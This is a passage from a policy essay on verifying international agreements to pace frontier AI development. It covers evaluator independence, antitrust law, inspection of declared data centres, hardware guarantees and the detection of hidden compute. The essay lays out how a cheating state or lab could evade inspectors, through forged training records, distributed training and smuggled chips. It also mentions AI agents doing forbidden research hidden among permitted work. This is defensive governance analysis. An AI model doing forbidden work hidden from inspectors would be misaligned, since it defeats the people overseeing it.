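Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs permission to publish. Faculty, another evaluator, is Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against doing other significant business with the companies they assess.

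METR's earlier study of Anthropic, which was not part of the embedded programme, is an example of what outsiders can find. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. From the numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public would have struggled to learn of this discrepancy if only Anthropic's staff had read both versions.

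Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and useful to rivals. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted details and whether important findings depended on them.

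An evaluator enforcing a speed limit could report whether a company had exceeded it without revealing any research methods, but it would have to report quickly. If rivals learned that a company was cheating only after 16 weeks, the time METR's review of Anthropic's July models took to appear, the cheater would have gained nearly two months of full-speed progress with g at 0.5. The evaluator would also need to know about all the computing facilities the company used, which checks on data centres could help identify.

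### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. Public safety is a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to train their models more slowly, a judge might well treat them as a cartel and reject a similar safety argument.

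Some kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Companies may jointly lobby for a law that slows all of them. Courts tend to be more lenient towards shared technical standards and can weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. The Justice Department also lets companies ask in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing needs no agreement, because each company sets its own speed after observing its rival, which the law generally allows. But the companies need to see each other's progress. Prosecutors could treat a private exchange of training plans as evidence of collusion, so published reports from evaluators would be a much less risky source of this information.

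Congress could remove the problem by exempting an agreement from antitrust law or by setting the limit itself. If it set the limit, the companies would be obeying a law and would have no agreement to defend. Either step would require the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Whether pacing protects incumbents

The worry about cartels also underlies the complaint that pacing protects the leading companies. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made them. Anthropic already does the testing and auditing that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone. A small competitor would have to pay for similar work out of much lower revenue.

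How a rule affects the leading company depends on which companies it restrains. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader loses its lead by pacing, because it waits while the follower catches up at full speed. A limit that applies only at the frontier would have a similar effect, so a company trying to protect its position ought to dislike it. A rule that slowed every developer by the same proportion would be much better for the leader. Congress could exempt companies well behind the frontier, have a public agency choose the evaluators, and charge the largest companies for them.

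Amodei's position isn't purely self-serving either. In passages Zvi quotes, Amodei says that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies that comply with AI rules to remain open to lawsuits over harm they carelessly cause. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and the pledge it dropped in February makes that easy to believe. That risk is a good argument for writing the limits into law, where Anthropic couldn't revise them on its own.

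The model can't show whether pacing would harm customers, because it has only two companies and no newcomers. In practice, companies that slowed down together could also spend less on research and keep their prices high. A government that wanted the safety benefit without harming customers could keep the speed limit and make it easier for other companies to catch up, for example by requiring the leaders to share their safety methods.

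## Checking what happens at declared computing sites

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. A Chinese government deciding whether to hold back its own laboratories would want evidence that doesn't depend on an American company's goodwill, and Washington would want the same from China. Most proposals rely on data centres for that evidence, because frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips running for months and other inputs are harder to track. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space.

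A declared site is a computing facility that a party has reported and opened to checks. Inspectors there can learn a lot about its chips, but finding unreported sites takes different methods.

### Turning "slower" into something inspectors can check

Inspectors cannot measure a promise to develop AI more slowly, so Baker and colleagues translate such promises into measurable properties of models, data and code. For example, a halt becomes a ban on creating a model that performs better than the old one. A limit on training becomes a maximum number of operations, which inspectors can calculate from the model's design and the amount of training data.

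Some claims are much easier to check than others:

| Claim | What inspectors would need | Difficulty at a declared site |
|---|---|---|
| The site has no more than 10,000 AI chips | Access, a count and a way to track changes | Low |
| This model passed an agreed safety test | The result, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | Moderate |
| No training run exceeded an agreed size | An account of nearly all the site's computing | High |
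| No banned kind of training took place | The same account, plus checks of code and data | High for large runs, nearly impossible for small ones |
| Research used no more than a fifth of the compute | The same account, plus the purpose of each job | Very high |
| Models are improving no faster than agreed | A reliable measure of capability that also covers unreleased models | Nearly impossible to check directly |

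An inspector can count chips without learning anything about the software. A safety test is harder to verify, because the laboratory has to show that it tested the right model without handing the model over. Scher and Thiergart (2024) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of testing AI models is still at an early stage, so even a genuine pass may be weak evidence that a model is safe.

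Proving that something did not happen is harder still. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. A laboratory can show that it ran a permitted job by producing the records, but to show that it ran no banned job, it has to account for almost everything else its chips did. Even then, a job that needs only a few chips could fall within the margin of error, so Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

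A limit on the share of compute used for research raises another problem, because inspectors need to know what each job was for. A model answering questions about code uses the chips in much the same way whether a customer or one of the company's own researchers is asking.

A limit on the pace of progress is harder to check than a limit on chip numbers because progress doesn't come only from chips. Suppose a site keeps 10,000 chips for a year while its researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. The site can now train twice as many such models with the same chips. Inspectors enforcing a limit on pace would have to measure capability itself or follow the research closely enough to notice the new method.

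Pacing also allows some training, so inspectors have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. A stricter rule that pauses all large training runs may be easier to check, because any such run would be a breach.

Negotiators could replace part of a speed limit with a narrower claim. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a developer of verification tools, gives the example of a claim that certain chips, perhaps those used for internal AI research, are running a specific model that has passed certain tests. Under Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait, a laboratory could promise that its research chips will run only the previous model until the wait is over. Inspectors could check that promise, but they would have much more trouble showing that the new model had contributed nothing to its successor, since staff could learn from the new model in other ways.

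### One data centre under inspection

Suppose an agreement bans any training run larger than 200,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A laboratory declares a site with 10,000 AI chips, and inspectors examine a 60-day period. The chips could have done up to 600,000 chip-days of work in that time. The laboratory reports 380,000 for customers, 150,000 for training one permitted model, 50,000 for small experiments, and 20,000 lost to repairs.

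The inspectors first count the servers, open some of them and compare the serial numbers with the laboratory's list. This shows how many chips the building held that day, but not what they were doing. The inspectors also learn the site's layout and which chips it uses.

After that count, seals and cameras can give good evidence over the following weeks that the chips stayed where they were. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a server, and cameras record equipment entering or leaving. Baker and colleagues note that data centres already have security cameras, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, uses cameras designed to reveal tampering. Inspectors could also visit during construction to rule out hidden rooms. These measures would tell inspectors about staff movements and repairs, but nothing about the models.

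The laboratory also keeps workload records for each large job, which include the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. These records are only the laboratory's own account, and according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Because the records contain the laboratory's most valuable secrets, it could keep the files and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. This short code reveals almost nothing about the file, but it stops matching if anyone alters the file, so inspectors could detect later changes.

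To test that account, the inspectors re-run part of the computation. They choose random segments of the training record, each running from one checkpoint to the next, and see whether the declared code and data lead from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. If the laboratory has invented 5% of the record's 1,000 segments, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including a false one. Re-running 60 segments takes 6% of the original work, or 9,000 chip-days, which 150 chips could do in 60 days.

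The re-running would take place in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, while the laboratory controls every connection to the outside. The laboratory sends in its files, and the cluster might return only a pass or a fail. Lawfare describes the general principle, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data.

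A match is good but not conclusive evidence that the declared training produced the declared model, because chips introduce small random differences, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch. A forged record might also be wrong in only a few places, which a random sample would probably miss, so inspectors need some tests that cover the whole record using little compute. One of the best defences is to make the laboratory train on its data in a verifiably random order, but researchers have tested such defences only in limited experiments. A random order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data during training. This is a serious gap, given how much of their compute American companies now use for reinforcement learning.

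Re-running the declared jobs also can't show that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, the inspectors compare the site's power and network use with what those jobs should have needed. This comparison is imprecise because, as Baker and colleagues report, an AI chip may use anything from less than 1% to around 90% of its capacity, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. From power readings alone, inspectors may struggle to tell an inefficient job from an efficient one running alongside undeclared work. The readings also reveal when the site is busy and perhaps what kind of work it is doing, which a competitor would like to know.

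At the end, the inspectors check whether the computing they can't explain would be enough for a breach. If they can account for 95% of the 600,000 chip-days, the remaining 30,000 are far too few for a banned run. If they can account for only 60%, 240,000 remain, and the inspectors can't rule out a breach even if the laboratory is honest.

Ten similar sites, each with 5% of its computing unexplained, would together have 300,000 unexplained chip-days, enough for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model, could let groups of around 5,000 chips take part in a much larger run. Inspectors therefore need to consider a country's sites together, and even a site that looks too small to matter may need monitoring.

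A party that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. Baker and colleagues identify four things that inspectors have to establish: that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large jobs, and that no large undeclared cluster exists. An excellent system for re-running computations doesn't help much if inspectors are poor at any of the other three.

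### Security features on the chip

Inspectors would have to infer less from the outside if AI chips kept a reliable record of their own work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could log each job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. Confidential computing protects code and data during a computation, even from the chip's owner. Together, these features could produce a certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data, without revealing either.

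Both features already exist in some form. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing private information. But commercial chip designers don't usually plan for a government that owns the chips, controls the building and wants to defeat the security features. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after making the chip. If inspectors needed better chips, replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

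*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this use of confidential computing as requiring research and development. It identifies scale as the main limitation. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and Nvidia's H100 version did not support jobs spread across several, although Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would.

### Guarantee processors and enclosures

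Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would leave the checking to a separate processor beside the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call it a guarantee processor and want it to support verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. It might save snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors could compare with the declared job, or limit which other chips the AI chip can connect to. The enclosure protecting the processor and chip could be tamper-evident, showing that someone has interfered with it, while a more ambitious design would disable or destroy the chip in response.

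The processor could block a forbidden job as well as report it, which would make it more useful but also more threatening to a country whose rival has influence over the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, or letting inspectors see which chips have permission to operate without giving them the power to withhold that permission.

Both sides also have to trust the device. Either government might suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design, so the two could develop it together and justify every choice. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each side, and locking the device whenever their outputs disagree. In their example, this raises the cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. The two sides would still need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps made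 by putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, staff from each bloc, and detailed testing of perhaps one finished device in every thousand. At that rate, if a batch contains 1,000 compromised devices, there is a 63% chance that at least one is tested. With 3,000, the chance is 95%. This sampling could help expose preparations for a large secret training run, but it offers little protection against the theft of a model, which may take only one compromised device that would almost certainly escape testing.

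### Monitoring the network and power supply

Network taps record data passing between servers or individual chips. Inspectors can then compare a sample of the traffic with what the declared jobs should have produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic so that inspectors can verify it later. Since the recordings could contain models or customers' messages, they would have to go to a trusted cluster for analysis.

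Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but manufacturers would have to redesign networking hardware to let taps capture everything that passes between AI chips. That hardware is often proprietary or packaged with the chips. Taps further from the chips capture less, and they are of little use on encrypted traffic unless the laboratory shares the key with the analysis system.

A simpler method restricts the network without reading the traffic on it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry the text a chatbot produces, but not the much larger updates groups would have to exchange to train one big model together. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without seeing any code. This would suit a pause in which companies keep serving their existing models. It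 would do less to limit reinforcement learning, because much of that work is running a model and collecting its answers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover more than the initial training run.

Power sensors would be less intrusive than taps that record data, and researchers are now trying to use them to learn more than a site's total power consumption. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current in Nvidia H200 chips during training, ordinary use and non-AI work. Some of the training was hidden inside declared customer service. Sensors on every chip would give the smallest errors, but Baker and colleagues note that this could require millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

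### What negotiators could use now

The methods differ greatly in readiness:

| Method | Readiness and estimated development time |
|---|---|
| Site inspections, chip counts and cameras | Available immediately if governments grant access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Available with little preparation, but of uncertain reliability (Baker and colleagues) |
| Limits on network connections | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
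| Confidential computing | Works today on a limited scale for less sensitive information (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) |
| FlexHEGs | Under two years to design and test one version, which engineers could then add to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Secure system for checking highly sensitive work at scale | A few years of intense effort (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) |
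| Network taps and power sensors | Could fit existing chips, but researchers still have to solve problems in building them and interpreting the data (Baker and colleagues) |

These development times assume that somebody does the work. Scher and Thiergart made their two-year estimate for FlexHEGs in November 2024. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research that year, and an expected $2–10 million more in 2025 for hardware methods in general. This is very little for equipment that would have to withstand attacks by major governments.

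Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification: chip security features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect the layers that depend on people to provide some assurance fairly soon. The technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress.

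The layers based on people work because a large project is hard to keep secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft. An inspector might ask several engineers whether a particular cluster had trained anything during a certain month and compare their answers. A government could still confine a breach to a small, closely watched group. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research, so interviews may become less reliable as recursive self-improvement makes them more important.

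Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. They think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement very soon if they had to. Most of the methods in their report require years of research, but they argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if no trusted device can examine a computing job without revealing its details, the laboratory could let inspectors look at its code, provided its government is willing to show a rival its secrets.

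Current methods are better suited to checking a cap on chips or a pause in large training runs than a limit on a laboratory's rate of improvement. Inspectors could count the chips, watch the doors, restrict the network and interview staff, but they couldn't use these methods to establish that the laboratory had stayed below the agreed rate.

American and Chinese researchers have begun to look at these options together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how the two countries could turn shared goals into concrete claims. They identify three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections, interviews and embedded evaluators fit most naturally under oversight. Cryptographic records and re-run computations are closer to proof, while chip features, network taps and power sensors belong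 with infrastructure. Some methods fit more than one category. For example, a guarantee processor is infrastructure that can also produce proof.

Only the oversight methods are largely ready, and they require the most trust in people. Proof-based methods could reveal less to inspectors, but they rely on secure equipment that both sides accept. Infrastructure would give continuous coverage once it was built and installed. Shih and colleagues also find that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and call for more research, testing and talks with officials and industry. Joint development would help with trust, because neither country would have to accept a sealed device from the other.

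Proof-based methods also have support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, Dong argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model's weights or data.

China already has some of the legal powers that oversight requires. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services. These powers apply only when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover models kept for internal research. Chinese rules also don't give independent evaluators a continuing role during a model's development. An agreement on pace would need to cover internal models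 and give evaluators that role.

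## Finding undeclared computing and hidden progress

Inspectors can account for every chip at a declared site and still miss a cluster that nobody reported. But a secret programme needs chips, buildings, electricity and staff, which all leave traces outsiders can look for.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. A cheating government could spread its chips over many ordinary-looking buildings, but most of the chips would still come from a few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. In the scheme they describe, a factory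 that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production.

New chips could help confirm their location by responding to signals from servers around the world, because a quick response means the chip is near the server that sent the signal. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the responses, so this works only if the chip resists tampering.

For chips already sold, inspectors would have to compare sales records with what they find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of records from manufacturers and distributors, on the grounds that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors,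 although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The records reveal a gap of about 50,000 but don't show where those processors went.

Resale weakens this method because each new owner may keep worse records than the last. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes Chinese dealers who use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys.

### How complete the first count would be

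Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

Smuggling would make a count of China's chips uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations, many of them unproven in court, cover nearly 300,000. Epoch AI's best guess is that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but the true share could be from 10% to 80%.

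Selling these chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them, so the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted an honest count. The US government would have much more trouble checking whether China had declared them all.

A count of chips on Chinese soil would miss those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, even though nobody is hiding them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. The range is wide because the providers don't publish the figure. 80,000 Hours mentions that Tencent rents top chips from the American company Oracle and that ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. To cover these chips, the agreement would have to include the host countries or require cloud companies to report who uses their chips.

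The count also depends on which chips are included. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and fall just under the export limits. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count the country's chips by every route, but still calls the total an unanswered question.

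Chips made before the first count are the main gap. Once an agreement is in force, inspectors can watch the factories, but a chip missed in the first count may stay hidden for as long as it works. Even a 99% complete count would miss about 200,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips, enough for 20 sites of 10,000 chips each.

A government that expected a deal could also start hiding chips early. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before a deal could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. Those shares of today's stock would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its side competently. Governments could reduce this risk by registering chips before they begin to negotiate.

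Hidden chips make up a smaller share of total compute as the declared stock grows. If declared compute doubled every year, a hidden share of 1% would fall to about 0.25% after two years. But if the agreement stopped declared compute from growing, the hidden share would stay about the same until the hidden chips wore out.

### Looking for buildings, heat and power

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. Infrared images also show the heat that a building gives off, though not what produces it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that these signs fade quickly as sites get smaller:

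| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

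The worldwide counts rest on 2023 estimates and are probably too low.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single image classifier, which identified every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but no one was trying to hide the data centres in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a secret site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

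Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how private satellite images exposed Chinese missile silos. Data centres are harder to identify than silos because they may look like warehouses. Finding one also doesn't reveal how many chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates capacity from cooling equipment, but it told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that actual cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate.

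Electricity records offer another clue, because AI chips running day and night draw a steady load, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw similarly steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites, some far larger than 10 MW. The records are less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share with inspectors, but outsiders usually need the utility's cooperation to get them.

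### Paper trails and people

A secret project also has to buy things and sign contracts. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought inside larger contracts. It found another 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade data. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved data centres designed around chips the United States forbids China to buy. It isn't clear that the owners could get the chips.

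Even the Chinese military publishes procurement documents. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of them and finds that the military has been acquiring advanced American chips. But these buyers were evading American export rules, so their own government had little reason to hide the documents. A government breaking a treaty could stop publishing them. It would have less control over foreign suppliers' records, although much of the equipment in a data centre also has ordinary uses.

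Whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose as well as its location. Like interviews, though, they are less useful when only a small, loyal group knows about the breach.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept communications without the other government's consent. Other countries can't easily check the findings, though, and publishing the evidence may expose the source. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but fill it with disinformation and noise, which makes human sources more important. But counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate.

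### Combining the evidence

If inspectors had five independent channels of evidence, each with a 20% chance of revealing a secret site in a given year, the chance that at least one would reveal it that year would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares such a combination to layers of Swiss cheese, where one layer covers the holes in another.

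In practice, detection channels miss some of the same programmes. A smaller site is harder to see by satellite, draws less power and employs fewer people who might talk. Suppose there are five channels, and half of secret programmes are careless, with a 35% chance of detection by each channel, while half are careful, with a 5% chance. Each channel still detects 20% of programmes on average, but the chance that at least one channel detects a programme is 56%, compared with 67% if every programme had a 20% chance of detection by each channel. For the careful programmes it is only 23%, and a government that knows the other side is looking will probably be careful.

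Innocent sites can also set off alarms. Suppose there are 200 possible sites, one of them is cheating, and each innocent site has a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm in a year. Inspectors should expect about four false alarms (199 × 0.02) and a 67% chance of a true one, so about 14% of alarms would be real (0.67 / 4.65). If the cheating site is one of the careful ones, only about 5% would be real.

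With odds like these, an alarm justifies a closer look but is a poor reason to retaliate. A challenge inspection lets one party demand access at short notice to a site the other has not declared. In the example, following up every alarm would take nearly five inspections a year on average. A limit of two a year would leave more than half of the alarms unexamined.

A good inspection would settle most cases. If inspectors recognised 90% of real secret sites and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ones, a positive finding would raise the chance of cheating from 14% to about 94%, while a negative one would lower it to less than 2%. Since most inspected sites would be legitimate, the parties should treat these visits as routine. The hosts could also limit inspectors to checking for AI chips, so that a false alarm doesn't expose unrelated military or commercial secrets.

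Inspectors need to know where to look and must arrive before the owner can prepare. In testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a press investigation that found smugglers had used advance notice to pass off other servers as the missing ones. A government might also refuse access. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself, so that a government that blocked an inspection to avoid exposure would still face consequences.

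Small sites would overwhelm this system with false alarms. If there were 10,000 candidates instead of 200 and the rates stayed the same, inspectors would face about 200 false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 300 would be real.

### When less compute is enough

Even a complete chip count loses some of its value as researchers find ways to do more with each chip. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their estimates ranged from five to 14 months.

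Figures from earlier sections give a similar answer. If each doubling of compute is equivalent to 3.25 months of progress, a year of progress equals about 3.7 doublings. Gan assumes that compute doubles twice a year, which leaves 1.7 doublings for better methods. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves about every seven months. This is only a rough check because it combines two uncertain estimates. The pace may now be faster if AI is speeding up research across the industry, as METR found it doing at Anthropic.

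If the computing needed for a given model halves every eight months, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in two years and about 160 in four. Satellites can usually find a 10,000-chip cluster if nobody hides it. A 1,250-chip cluster could have the same cooling equipment as a hospital, and a 160-chip cluster would need little more space than a shipping container. Across the full range of halving times, the two-year figure could be from about 360 to 3,000 chips. Better chips would reduce these numbers further.

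A fixed limit on training runs would therefore stop covering the models it was written for. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps halving at the same rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ less than seven years from now. Negotiators could lower the limit on a schedule, but inspectors would then have to monitor more and smaller sites every year.

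A fixed limit would still slow the frontier. If training runs stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at about 40% of its former pace (1.5 of the 3.7 yearly doublings). That would not be a pause, but it might be acceptable under an agreement on pacing.

People disagree about how much a small secret project would gain from better methods. One commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until that year, claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large scale. If so, small clusters would gain much less than the calculation above suggests. Another commenter expects researchers to find a fundamentally more efficient method that works on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres nearly useless.

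The scenario's plan restricts research into better algorithms and makes the permitted research public, so that each country can see what the other is doing. But a secret project can read the published research too. This is partly why the plan lets declared compute grow, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Critics of the plan would prefer to limit compute, or to restrict publication as governments do with some military technology. Restricting publication would keep new methods from secret projects, but would also make the risks harder for the public to judge.

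Distributed training creates a similar problem even if algorithms do not improve. Ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips have as much raw computing power as one site of 10,000, and each would be hard to recognise in satellite images. Connections between sites are slower, so the training may be less efficient. The project would also need more buildings and probably more staff, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more chances to expose it. Methods that need less communication between chips would reduce the loss of efficiency but not the added risk of exposure.

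AI agents could also do forbidden research on declared chips, where inspectors would struggle to tell it from permitted work. The 30,000 chip-days left unexplained in the earlier inspection example would allow 300 experiments of 100 chip-days each. If one of those experiments showed how to halve the compute needed for the next model, the laboratory would have made forbidden progress.

Inspectors would have to catch this from inside the laboratory, by reading the agents' logs and the code they write. They could also test new models for abilities that the declared methods and compute don't explain. A laboratory could avoid that test by keeping its discovery out of every declared model until it was ready to leave the agreement.

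## How much detection an agreement needs

Inspectors will miss some cheating, so negotiators have to decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A moderate chance of detection can be enough if the response would wipe out the gain, but even certain detection wouldn't help if there would be no response.

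In the 1980s, the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond and "thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation", according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. In a book for SIPRI, a peace research institute, Allan Krass concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that no other standard was workable. Inspectors can miss small breaches and still meet this standard, as long as they find large ones quickly.

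### The response window

The response window is the time in which a country can still answer a breakout. For a leader that has paused, Gan calculates it as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its research. Inspectors have to find the breach within that window.

They also have to leave time for officials to decide what the finding means. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, separates collecting and analysing information from evaluating it, which she calls an essentially political step. Political leaders decide whether the evidence shows a violation and whether the violation matters before they choose a response.

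Suppose the follower needs 8.6 months to catch up. Inspectors discover its secret programme after five months, officials take two months to agree that it is serious, and the leader's laboratories need another month to restart. The leader resumes after eight months, still slightly ahead. If the officials take one more month to agree, the leader will have fallen behind by the time it resumes.

Five hundred undeclared chips would prove a breach but probably wouldn't change who leads. Officials would find a cluster of 20,000 chips with an unknown purpose much harder to judge. Negotiators could save time by agreeing in advance how large a breach would justify resuming research.

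The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar standard for nuclear material. It tries to detect a diversion within roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested its methods. An AI agreement would need a similarly cautious assumption about how much a cheater had prepared.

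### Gan's monitoring game

Gan models a mutual pause as a game between a leader and a follower to estimate how much monitoring it would need. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to comply or break out by secretly resuming research. If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the other country can resume too, and both are then in a race. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

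Each country values the possible outcomes as follows:

- Both hold back: 2.5
- It breaks out and its rival does not answer in time: 3.2
- Both race: 1.0
- It waits while its rival advances: 0.6

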